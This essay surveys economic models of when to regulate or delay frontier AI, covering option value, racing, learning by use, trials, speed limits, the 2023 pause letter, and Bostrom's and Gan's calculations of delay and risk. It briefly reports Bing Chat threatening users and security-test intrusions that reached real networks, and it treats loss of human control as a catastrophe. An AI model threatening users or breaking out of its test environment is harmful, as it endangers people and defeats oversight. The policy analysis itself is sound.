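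The argument is weaker against rules that legislators can repeal, because these also keep an option open. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, describe AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. A government can use the last three only after it has adopted a rule. Gibson and Tang recommend erring on the side of caution, because the harm could be near-existential, and reopening decisions as evidence arrives. They use the same theory as Rinehart but put more weight on the harm and are more hopeful about revising rules.

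Rinehart acknowledges that the regulator's option has a cost for companies, which experience it as regulatory uncertainty. For this reason, some seek federal rules, even ones that are expensive to follow. In the example with a first-period loss of 30, waiting is ahead by only 4, so acting early would be better if waiting added more than 4 to companies' costs from uncertainty. Only the added cost counts, because an early rule that might soon be repealed would also create uncertainty.

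Rinehart considers detection more important than prevention for existential risks. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether the government can detect the danger and respond in time.

### What a government needs to use the option

Winter and Bullock also worry about premature rules. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But they argue that a government can respond well later only if it already has the necessary information, staff and legal authority, which take years to build.

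In the two-period example, the cost of 8 for waiting assumes that the government learns the truth and immediately imposes a rule that works. If the government has only a 50 percent chance of being ready, and no rule covers the second period when it isn't, waiting costs 15, which is more than the repealable rule costs. Waiting is the best plan only if the chance of being ready is above 71 percent. A new agency that costs 2 and raises that chance from 50 to 90 percent would reduce the total cost of waiting to 11.4, making it the best plan again.

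Several of Winter and Bullock's proposals would help a government get accurate information about AI risk. They want frontier developers to report safety test results and independent auditors to check those reports. They also want broader protection for whistleblowers, because California's SB 53 covers only employees whose work involves catastrophic risks. An employee elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger may have no protection if the company has broken no law.

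The burden of such reporting is disputed. Winter and Bullock say that an abandoned proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security would have required about five companies to send one email every few months, while Rinehart estimates that a reporting rule from the same bureau would take up to 1,140 hours. Somebody has to gather and check the information before emailing it, but even 1,140 hours is little work for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

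Staff are harder to get, because AI companies can pay far more than governments. Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has ten times the funding of its American counterpart. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts the US government could call on in an emergency. Existing agencies can also lose capacity. A reader replying to Bullock's article argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would find it hard to build expert staff after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 ended its independence from the president. Rinehart had listed an FTC investigation among the tools already available.

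Legal authority has to be flexible enough for the government to act on what it learns. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's threshold would have required a new bill, while a regulator with the power to define which models were covered could have updated the definition much sooner.

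Winter and Bullock say that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation. Option value alone cannot justify this. In the two-period example, a government that can neither learn the truth nor act later does best by adopting a rule early, at a cost of 20. Being fully able to do both reduces the cost to 8, so that ability is worth spending up to 12 on. Their conclusion depends on their premise that AI may change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would make every number in the example enormous.

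Critics object that a government given new tools will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials should oversee the agencies, and that evaluations and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse. They leave out wider emergency powers because of this objection, citing the US government's use of such powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. This limit seems right, because the ability to learn about a danger is useful under any of the plans, while emergency powers can do serious harm.

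### Competition and the developer's reason to wait

Developers also have the option of holding a model back until they know more about its safety. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that competition can destroy the value of this option, no matter how large the possible catastrophe.

In Tan's model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader the rest. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D, no matter who caused it. The expected payoffs are:

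- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player will therefore deploy first if V is larger than I / ((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10, D is 100 and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. Each player wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5. But the leader expects a positive payoff only if V is above 37.5, and the two players together gain only if it is above 62.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, a player deploys first even though it expects a loss, because following would be worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it. If D doubles to 200, the top of the range rises to 62.5 and the bottom stays at 12.5.

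The race is even harder to stop if each player believes its own AI is safer, because a player who fears catastrophe more then has a stronger reason to race. If a player puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss from catastrophe. With the original numbers, the value at which the player deploys then falls from 12.5 to zero.

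The model leaves out the important possibility that both players wait. Information would have value in that case, because safety research would raise π for both of them. Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead once the race is under way, and leaves the value of waiting to future research. The result therefore shows only that waiting is useless if the rival does not wait too. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

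Other models also differ from Tan's on the effect of a larger risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever only when the risk is low. Secrecy makes restraint harder in their model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that a longer gap between developing abilities internally and releasing them makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

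*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for both views. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, which is consistent with Tan's account of competition. But participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so restraint may be possible if each side can see that the other is holding back. Because the experiment used an idealised game, it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size in real companies.

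Tan proposes two ways to make waiting worthwhile again. The first is a deposit that a developer loses if it deploys AGI without independent safety certification. In the numerical example, a liability of 100 raises the deployment point from 12.5 to 37.5, and a liability of 200 raises it to 62.5, the point at which the players gain overall. Tan concedes that no company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. The second is to give the follower a share of the prize. A 40 percent share also raises the deployment point to 62.5.

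A regulator that postpones a rule to learn more therefore cannot count on developers to be careful in the meantime. If racing raises the first-period loss in the two-period example from 30 to 80, the best plan changes from waiting to the repealable rule. A national rule can remove the pressure to race among domestic companies by binding them all at once, but it cannot do so for rivals abroad. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Developers may therefore keep racing even after news that convinces a regulator to act.

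## Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the two-period example, the planner learned the truth after one period whether or not a rule was in force. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether learning is so independent of the rules. Society can hold a technology back and still learn about its dangers if they become known over time, for example through laboratory research. But if they become known only when people use the technology, holding it back also delays that knowledge, and the careful choice may be to adopt it sooner.

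### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2023) ask how quickly an economy should switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may prove harmful. In their model, a social planner decides sector by sector, without knowing whether a "disaster" will reveal widespread harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic. Suppose the chance that a disaster will ever come starts at 20 percent, and that such a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance falls to about 8 percent.

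The best plan is to adopt slowly, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. In the paper's numerical example, a disaster costs each affected sector one to five times its output, and each sector that has switched has a 50 percent chance of being stuck with the new technology. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption takes about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when the new technology improves faster because misuse becomes more damaging, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come.

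Part of this slowness comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally good, so switching brings no benefit at first. With the slower growth rate, the paper's formula implies that no sector should switch for 18 years. If the new technology were 20 percent better from the start, the first sectors would switch after about three years and the last after about 35.

The advice to wait assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity, and acknowledge that early adoption could in practice speed up learning or increase the risk.

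Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media platforms could earn money from AI-generated disinformation that badly damages democracy. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. The paper suggests banning the technology until a set date in the sectors with the most potential for damage, and leaving the rest free to use it. It proves that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation when sectors differ only in the damage they could suffer.

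### When use reveals the danger

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), information about harm comes from using AI rather than from waiting. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods, without knowing whether it is harmful. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses adopted, so the planner learns nothing without adoption.

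Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the AI is harmful, also does damage of 3. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt only if the chance of harm were below a third. At 40 percent, adoption has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But adoption also reveals whether the AI is harmful, and a planner who can reverse it would continue in the second period only if the AI is safe. There is a 60 percent chance of this, and it would bring a further benefit of 1, so the total expected gain is 0.4. If adoption can be reversed, adopting at once is worthwhile up to a 50 percent chance of harm.

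The table shows the best level of first-period adoption, ignoring discounting. In the last column, learning does not depend on use, and a laboratory has a 50 percent chance of detecting any harm during the first period. (The formulas printed in the 2024 draft contain algebra slips, so these figures come from its expressions for expected welfare.)

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
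|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 30% | Full | Full | 58% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% | None |
| 40% | None | Full | None | None |

At a 35 percent chance of harm, whether the planner should adopt fully, partly or not at all depends on how people learn and what they can undo. When adoption is irreversible, learning by use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a slightly pessimistic one more willing to adopt, because a partial start can be worth the risk for what people learn from it.

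Gans expects laboratory evidence to work well for products such as drugs, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology, as students and social media users do. AI hacking involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can test a model on a simulated network, without releasing it, to see whether it can break in. They would find it much harder to learn in a laboratory how many criminals would use the model, or how quickly defenders would repair their software.

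The case for early adoption is weakest for catastrophes. In this model, limited adoption does limited damage, so the planner can learn about the risks without causing much harm. That does not hold if the first sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself. Gans is mainly concerned with familiar harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Even learning in the laboratory can hurt outsiders, as the intrusions during security tests in 2026 showed.

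### A limited trial before wide release

A regulator can also create information deliberately. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer with an algorithm that users value but that may harm other people. Nobody knows how large the harm is. The developer's estimate is never higher than the regulator's and is usually lower, but the regulator cannot observe it exactly. A release in the first period is reversible because the developer can withdraw the algorithm before the second period.

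The best policy has two stages:

1. The regulator allows full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. Otherwise it permits only a trial with a limited number of users.
2. After the trial, the regulator uses the results to decide between wide release and withdrawal.

A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm, but it also does more harm. Suppose there are a million potential users and a trial with 10,000 of them would certainly produce the information. The chance of getting it rises with the square root of the trial's size, so a trial with 2,500 users would have a 50 percent chance. If the expected future gain per potential user from having the information is 1 percent of the expected net loss per trial user, the best trial has 2,500 users, but only 625 if the gain is half as large.

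The regulator could instead make developers pay for harm. This works if developers and the regulator agree about the risk, but a more optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases to too many users. A tax set in advance could correct for optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was, but developers would pretend to be worried to pay less. The regulator doesn't need to know this to cap the number of users, because every developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will use the whole allowance. This result assumes that no developer is more worried than the regulator, since such a developer might run too small a trial.

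Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024) is more favourable to liability. It compares two competing technological paths whose harms become known through use, and finds that liability often works better than restrictions imposed in advance. In its model, developers and the regulator have the same estimate of the risk. The two papers therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can judge the danger as well as a regulator can. This is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one harm to another.

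Limited trials already exist. Guerreiro and colleagues report that more than 50 financial regulators have followed Britain's 2015 scheme for testing new products on a limited number of customers. They also cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, as the kind of trial their model predicts a developer may choose voluntarily. But the model predicts that developers will tend to run trials that are too large and release products too readily, so there is still a case for regulation when trials are voluntary.

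If a release is irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, the two-stage policy becomes a single decision to allow or forbid it. The developer can still run a trial before publication, while the model is still on its own computers, so the regulator can learn something before deciding.

### A speed limit on scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. An AI company decides how far to scale up a technology at each date, and a regulator sets the rules. Neither knows whether the technology is good or bad, but both learn as its scale grows and as time passes. Some side effects may appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed. The company can stop scaling but cannot reverse it.

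The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it receives more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator does not know what private information the company has or how far the company's interests differ from society's, so it looks for the rule with the best worst-case result across all the possibilities for both.

The best rule is an adaptive speed limit, which the regulator constructs in three steps:

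1. Work out how quickly it would scale the technology if it were in direct control and had only its own information.
2. Make that path a cap on the company's scale at each date, with no tax or subsidy for staying below it.
3. As evidence arrives, raise the cap or leave it where it is, according to the same calculation.

Suppose a technology can operate at level 0, level 1 (a pilot) or level 10 (full scale) in each of two periods. Each level adds 1 to society's welfare per period if the technology is good and subtracts 2 if it is bad. The technology has a 30 percent chance of being bad, and a pilot reveals whether it is good or bad by the second period. Going to full scale immediately has an expected value of 2, while running a pilot and expanding only after good news has an expected value of 6.5. The cap on the level should therefore be 1 in the first period, then rise to 10 after good news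 or stay at 1 after bad news.

No rule can guarantee more than 6.5, the value of the regulator's own best plan, because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not. The speed limit guarantees 6.5. A company that has no extra information and bears only 1 percent of the harm would like to go to full scale immediately, so it goes up to the cap and follows the regulator's plan.

A company that stays below the cap has a reason, such as private evidence of danger. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, so whenever it gains from holding back, society gains too. If the company knows from the start whether the technology is bad, it keeps a bad technology at level 0 and takes a good one up to the cap, which gives society an expected 7.7. Most of the proof shows that this reasoning still works over many periods, when holding back today also affects what the company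 can do later.

The policy with the best guarantee does not always give the best average result. Without a speed limit, the same well-informed company would take a good technology to full scale at once and never start a bad one, for an expected value of 14. The limit protects society from a company that is both ignorant and careless, but it also delays a company that knows the technology is safe. A regulator with good evidence of what companies know might reasonably choose a looser limit.

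### Why the regulator would keep to it

Regulators sometimes announce a rule and later have a reason to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator has no other rule for the remaining periods that would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. They describe three ways in which a rule can fail this test:

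- The company may change its behaviour now to influence what the regulator does later.
- The company's behaviour may rule out some of the possibilities that the regulator designed the rule to guard against.
- The regulator may lose its reason to enforce the rule once the technology has reached a larger scale.

If the regulator in the example adds a small bonus for running the pilot, the guarantee is still 6.5. But a company that knows the technology is bad may now run the pilot anyway to collect the bonus, which lowers society's expected value from 7.7 to 6.5. The regulator would do better to cancel the bonus before the company chooses. A tax on running the pilot might instead discourage a company with no bad news from going as far as the regulator wants.

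For technologies with a finite number of levels, the paper proves that the speed limit is the only rule with the best guarantee that is also time-consistent. The proof works backwards from the last period. Any rule with the best guarantee must have the same caps as the speed limit and must not penalise a company for reaching them. If the rule also rewards the company for moving closer to a cap, the regulator can improve it by removing the reward. Once all such rewards are removed, the rule is the speed limit.

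This result covers a regulator's temptation to change a rule, but not lobbying or a change of government. The model has only one company, so it does not show whether a national speed limit would still help if a foreign rival kept scaling up faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. "Scale" could mean the number of users or the computing power used in training, and a limit on one might do little to control the other. Publishing a model's weights would be an especially large step under a limit on users, because it makes the model available to everyone at once.

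### Was the 2023 pause letter premature?

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), later had more than 31,000 signatures. It asked labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not quickly agree to pause. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) specified that people could keep using systems already on the market. The pause would therefore have allowed learning by waiting and by using existing models, but not by building more powerful ones.

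In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that with hindsight the letter "seems premature". They argued that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and that scaling had taught people a great deal about the benefits and dangers of AI.

The test intrusions and the rise in AI-assisted attacks later that year make the claim about harm harder to defend. The claim about learning has held up better, since developers learned from the intrusions that tests they had thought were isolated could reach real networks.

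These events do not show that March 2023 was the right time to pause. A six-month pause would have ended almost three years before the first intrusions. Unless its safety protocols had lasted and covered test security, it would probably have delayed similar incidents by about six months at most. It would also have postponed the benefits of later models.

But three quiet years do not prove the letter was a mistake either, since even a well-timed measure can start years before the crossing. A fair judgement would depend on the chance of serious harm in 2023 and the cost of the pause, which Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate. A better criticism, based on their theory, is that the length of a pause should depend on what people learn. The letter did say that confidence in a system's safety should increase with its potential effects, but its one specific demand was a minimum number of months. By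 the same theory, the bad news of 2026 is a stronger reason to limit the speed of scaling than anything known when the letter appeared.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The debate over how much evidence lawmakers need involves the same disagreement about learning. In September 2024, while California's governor was considering SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that passing significant legislation without clearly understanding the risks could do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

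Bommasani and colleagues called for evidence, but they also favoured more transparency from developers, suggested a registry of capable models, and wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real-world harm. They did not define "highly committal", though the term presumably covers rules that are expensive or hard to reverse. Some observers saw the call for evidence as an argument for doing nothing. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many of the people making such calls doubted that AI could cause catastrophes and opposed SB 1047.

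Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard can block the rules that would produce the evidence. They give several reasons to expect the existing evidence to miss some dangers:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong.
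- **Some harms are hard to measure.** Researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but subtler biases in its choice of words are harder to detect.
- **A good record can be misleading.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded on the tenth.

They also point to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They add that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list. This is a good reason to check the article's argument carefully, but it does not make it wrong.

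Casper and colleagues mainly propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, which would help to improve that understanding. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents and having outsiders assess the risks. In February 2025, they judged that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 and the United States only one, the creation of an AI institute. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois have since filled some of the American gaps.

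This distinction resolves much of the dispute. Before the crossing date, a restriction has no harm to prevent, but an information rule can already help planners decide when to restrict. In the two-period example with a first-period loss of 30, the expected loss from waiting is 16 if the planner never learns the truth and 8 if the planner always does. A reporting rule that raised the chance of learning from 25 to 75 percent would cut that expected loss from 14 to 10. The rule would be worth having if its burden were below 4, even while nobody knew whether the danger was real.

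Some rules, however, both gather information and change behaviour. Casper and colleagues would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors, which they hope will push developers towards better practice. A compulsory trial gathers information but also keeps a product from most of its customers. Requiring a trial therefore needs more evidence than requiring incident reports, but less than a permanent ban, because the trial will help to show whether the restriction should continue.

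Casper and colleagues respond to the worry that information rules will lead to heavier regulation by arguing that lawmakers would still have to decide to restrict AI. If the new evidence persuaded them to do so, the paper argues, the rules would have done their job. That is a good answer if lawmakers respond to the evidence, but a less convincing one if they respond mainly to alarming headlines. Bommasani and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, a blueprint that matches specific capabilities or demonstrated harms with possible policy responses. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could then agree in advance on what to do if it does.

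## How long a delay is worth its price

A delay in AI development needs an end date as well as a start date. While a company holds a model back, its researchers can make the model safer, but people go without its benefits and stay exposed to other dangers that it might have reduced. The planner should keep waiting as long as the next month's fall in catastrophe risk is worth more than the benefits lost and the background risk borne during that month. In symbols, the condition for waiting is

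ΔP × V > B + M

ΔP is how much one more month of waiting lowers the probability of catastrophe, and V is the value that a catastrophe would destroy. B is the value of the benefits lost that month, and M is the expected loss from background risks such as disease and war.

Suppose V is 1,000 units, B is 1 and M is 0.5. Waiting is then worthwhile while the risk falls by more than 0.15 percentage points a month. If the risk starts at 10 percent and research removes a twentieth of what remains each month, the first month lowers it by 0.5 points. After about two years the risk is down to 3 percent. Another month would lower it by only 0.15 points, so the delay should end.

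The condition depends on how fast the risk is falling, not on how high it is. If a planner faces a 30 percent risk and no research is reducing it, another month of delay gains nothing, and the planner has to choose between launching and giving up. The condition can mislead if safety research is slow now but will speed up later. The planner then has to compare the total effects of delays of different lengths instead of judging each month separately.

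### Bostrom's 97 percent limit

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI far more capable than humans. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for earlier work on human extinction risk, but this paper counts only the interests of people now alive. It compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year. The average remaining life would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, expected remaining life is (1 − x) ×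 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

If superintelligence did less for medicine and raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. Neither figure is a reason to accept such a risk when a few years of work could reduce it.

The main harm from delay in the paper is death from ordinary causes. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 16 months. If superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, a 16-month delay would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the risk by more than one percentage point. The required reduction would be smaller if the delay were shorter or if medicine could not prevent some deaths.

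### Adding safety progress

Bostrom next lets the planner wait while safety research reduces the risk. A person has a yearly chance m₀ of dying before the launch, set at 1/40, and m₁ of dying after a successful one, set at 1/1,400. The catastrophe risk P falls at a constant proportional rate g. Waiting one more year changes expected life in three ways:

- The lower risk adds gP/m₁ years.
- The person lives through the year of waiting, which adds 1 year.
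- The person may die before the launch, which costs m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years.

Waiting is worthwhile while the two gains exceed the loss, which means while

P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, g is 0.105 and the right-hand side is about 19 percent. A planner who starts with a 50 percent risk should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, while one who starts with a 20 percent risk should wait eight months.

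The next table gives sample delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50 percent. The third column discounts later years of life at 3 percent a year. The last column also assumes that a year of life after the launch is twice as good as one before it.

| Risk removed each year | Basic model | With discounting | With discounting and better lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now |
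| 0.1% | Launch now | 142 years | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

In the basic model, the best delay is longest when progress is moderate. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls to the level at which waiting is no longer worthwhile. When it is very slow, people would die of other causes before the risk fell much, so they do better to accept the risk while they can still benefit. As the rate of progress, g, approaches zero, the acceptable risk rises to 97 percent, as in the simplest version of the model.

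Slow safety progress shortens the delay only if launching is already worth the risk. Discounting reduces the value of a very long life, which lowers the highest acceptable risk, assuming no safety progress, from 97 to 44 percent. A 50 percent risk is then too high, and slow safety research means waiting decades or centuries to launch. Doubling the assumed quality of life after launch raises the limit to 72 percent, so launching at once is best again. When safety progress is slow, changing one hard-to-test assumption can therefore switch the recommendation between "now" and "never".

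Bostrom also considers risk-averse people, who would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. With 10 percent yearly progress, risk aversion lengthens the delay in the last column from 6.7 to 8.4 years.

### What the short delays depend on

The shortest delays are sensitive to assumptions about who counts, how many people die during the delay and how much medicine would improve. The table below starts from the case with 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, then changes one assumption at a time.

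| Assumption | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months |
| The yearly death rate before the launch is 0.8%, as it is now | 11 years |
| A successful launch gives people 60 remaining years, not 1,400 | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other extinction risks are 0.1% a year | 29 years |

The second row matters because the model treats death as equally likely in every year, so someone expected to live 40 more years has a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next one. But most deaths come late in life, and 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. The model therefore overstates deaths in the early years of a delay by a factor of about three. Today's population would die somewhat faster as it aged, so the true figure is a little below 11 years, but still far above eight months.

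The last row shows the effect of leaving out future generations. If everyone now alive dies of ordinary causes, other people take their place, but extinction also prevents all later lives. A planner who cares only about avoiding extinction would wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 1 percent.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects strongly to this omission. The omission is surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to establish concern for the far future. Bostrom does say that he leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which half of the problem to publish first, since policymakers may take the results literally.

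Bostrom has replied to critics that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complete moral view, so its implications are worth working out separately. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the delays in the tables show what follows if that concern alone decides the question, and are not recommendations.

Bostrom also considers people who care about each other. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This reasoning doesn't cover people who care about unborn descendants or who want humanity to continue.

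Another problem is consent, which Haggstrom notes that Bostrom's paper does not discuss. He argues that anyone launching superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery supports this objection, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when an operation would raise life expectancy, and the patient may refuse for reasons unrelated to lifespan. Haggstrom suspects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. The model does not account for such a refusal.

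People would find it hard to agree on a delay because their interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually shorten the best delay further, though the young would bear much of the added risk.

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But medicine could also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable 90 percent fall in age-related decline could justify postponing the launch by 50 years, because most people could then expect to survive the wait. The paper's main tables leave out the chance of such a breakthrough, so they may overstate the harm of waiting.

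People who think the risk is high can favour a long delay even under Bostrom's basic model. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that forecasts AI development, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. In a separate exercise, the group put the risk of catastrophe from full-speed development at 75 percent. If that were the risk of everyone dying, and research removed 10 percent of it a year, the best delay in the basic model would be about 13 years. Counted from 2026, that delay would end around 2039, close to the group's proposed date. Much of the apparent disagreement between supporters of short and long pauses may therefore come from different estimates of the initial risk.

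### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Public proposals to slow AI often include promises both to keep the danger below some level and to avoid losing the lead to a rival. Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can keep both promises. The first is a ceiling on the hazard, which is the chance each month of a catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The second is a deadline, under which no capability milestone may arrive more than a set number of months late.

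In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI models more capable and making them safer. Operating a capable AI model and advancing to a stronger one both create danger. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that multiplies both dangers by e^(−S), so each additional 0.69 units halves the hazard of every later AI model.

The numerical scenario covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, about the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. These inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and Gan states that they are not measurements.

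The ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is about 4.9 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the danger of operating the final model would be 57 times as high, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months in the main scenario, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months. This looks feasible, because the deadline leaves 30 months (the original 18 plus 12).

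But nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as in the main scenario, the halvings would take 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 57 percent of the main scenario's productivity, and in practice more, because at 57 percent no computing power is left for developing the models.

Gan's solution is for the laboratory to spend all its computing power on safety research for 12 months, then follow its original development path exactly one year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of that year it has quadrupled and capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half. The laboratory can spend the rest on safety until development is complete. The policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario.

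| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Value of five years of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest learn-first policy that keeps both promises | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent loss falls entirely within the first 30 months, when customers get no service. A company might not survive that, even if society considered the loss small. Under the policy with the smallest loss, learning takes only 7.5 months and customers keep getting service during development. But a regulator can rely on that policy only with good evidence that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

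Gan reports the loss of services without converting it into lives, and leaves out the medical benefits that dominate Bostrom's calculation. During a one-year delay, ordinary causes would kill about 0.8 percent of the people now alive. If loss of control killed everyone, cutting its probability from 75 to 8 percent would save far more lives in expectation, even counting only people now alive.

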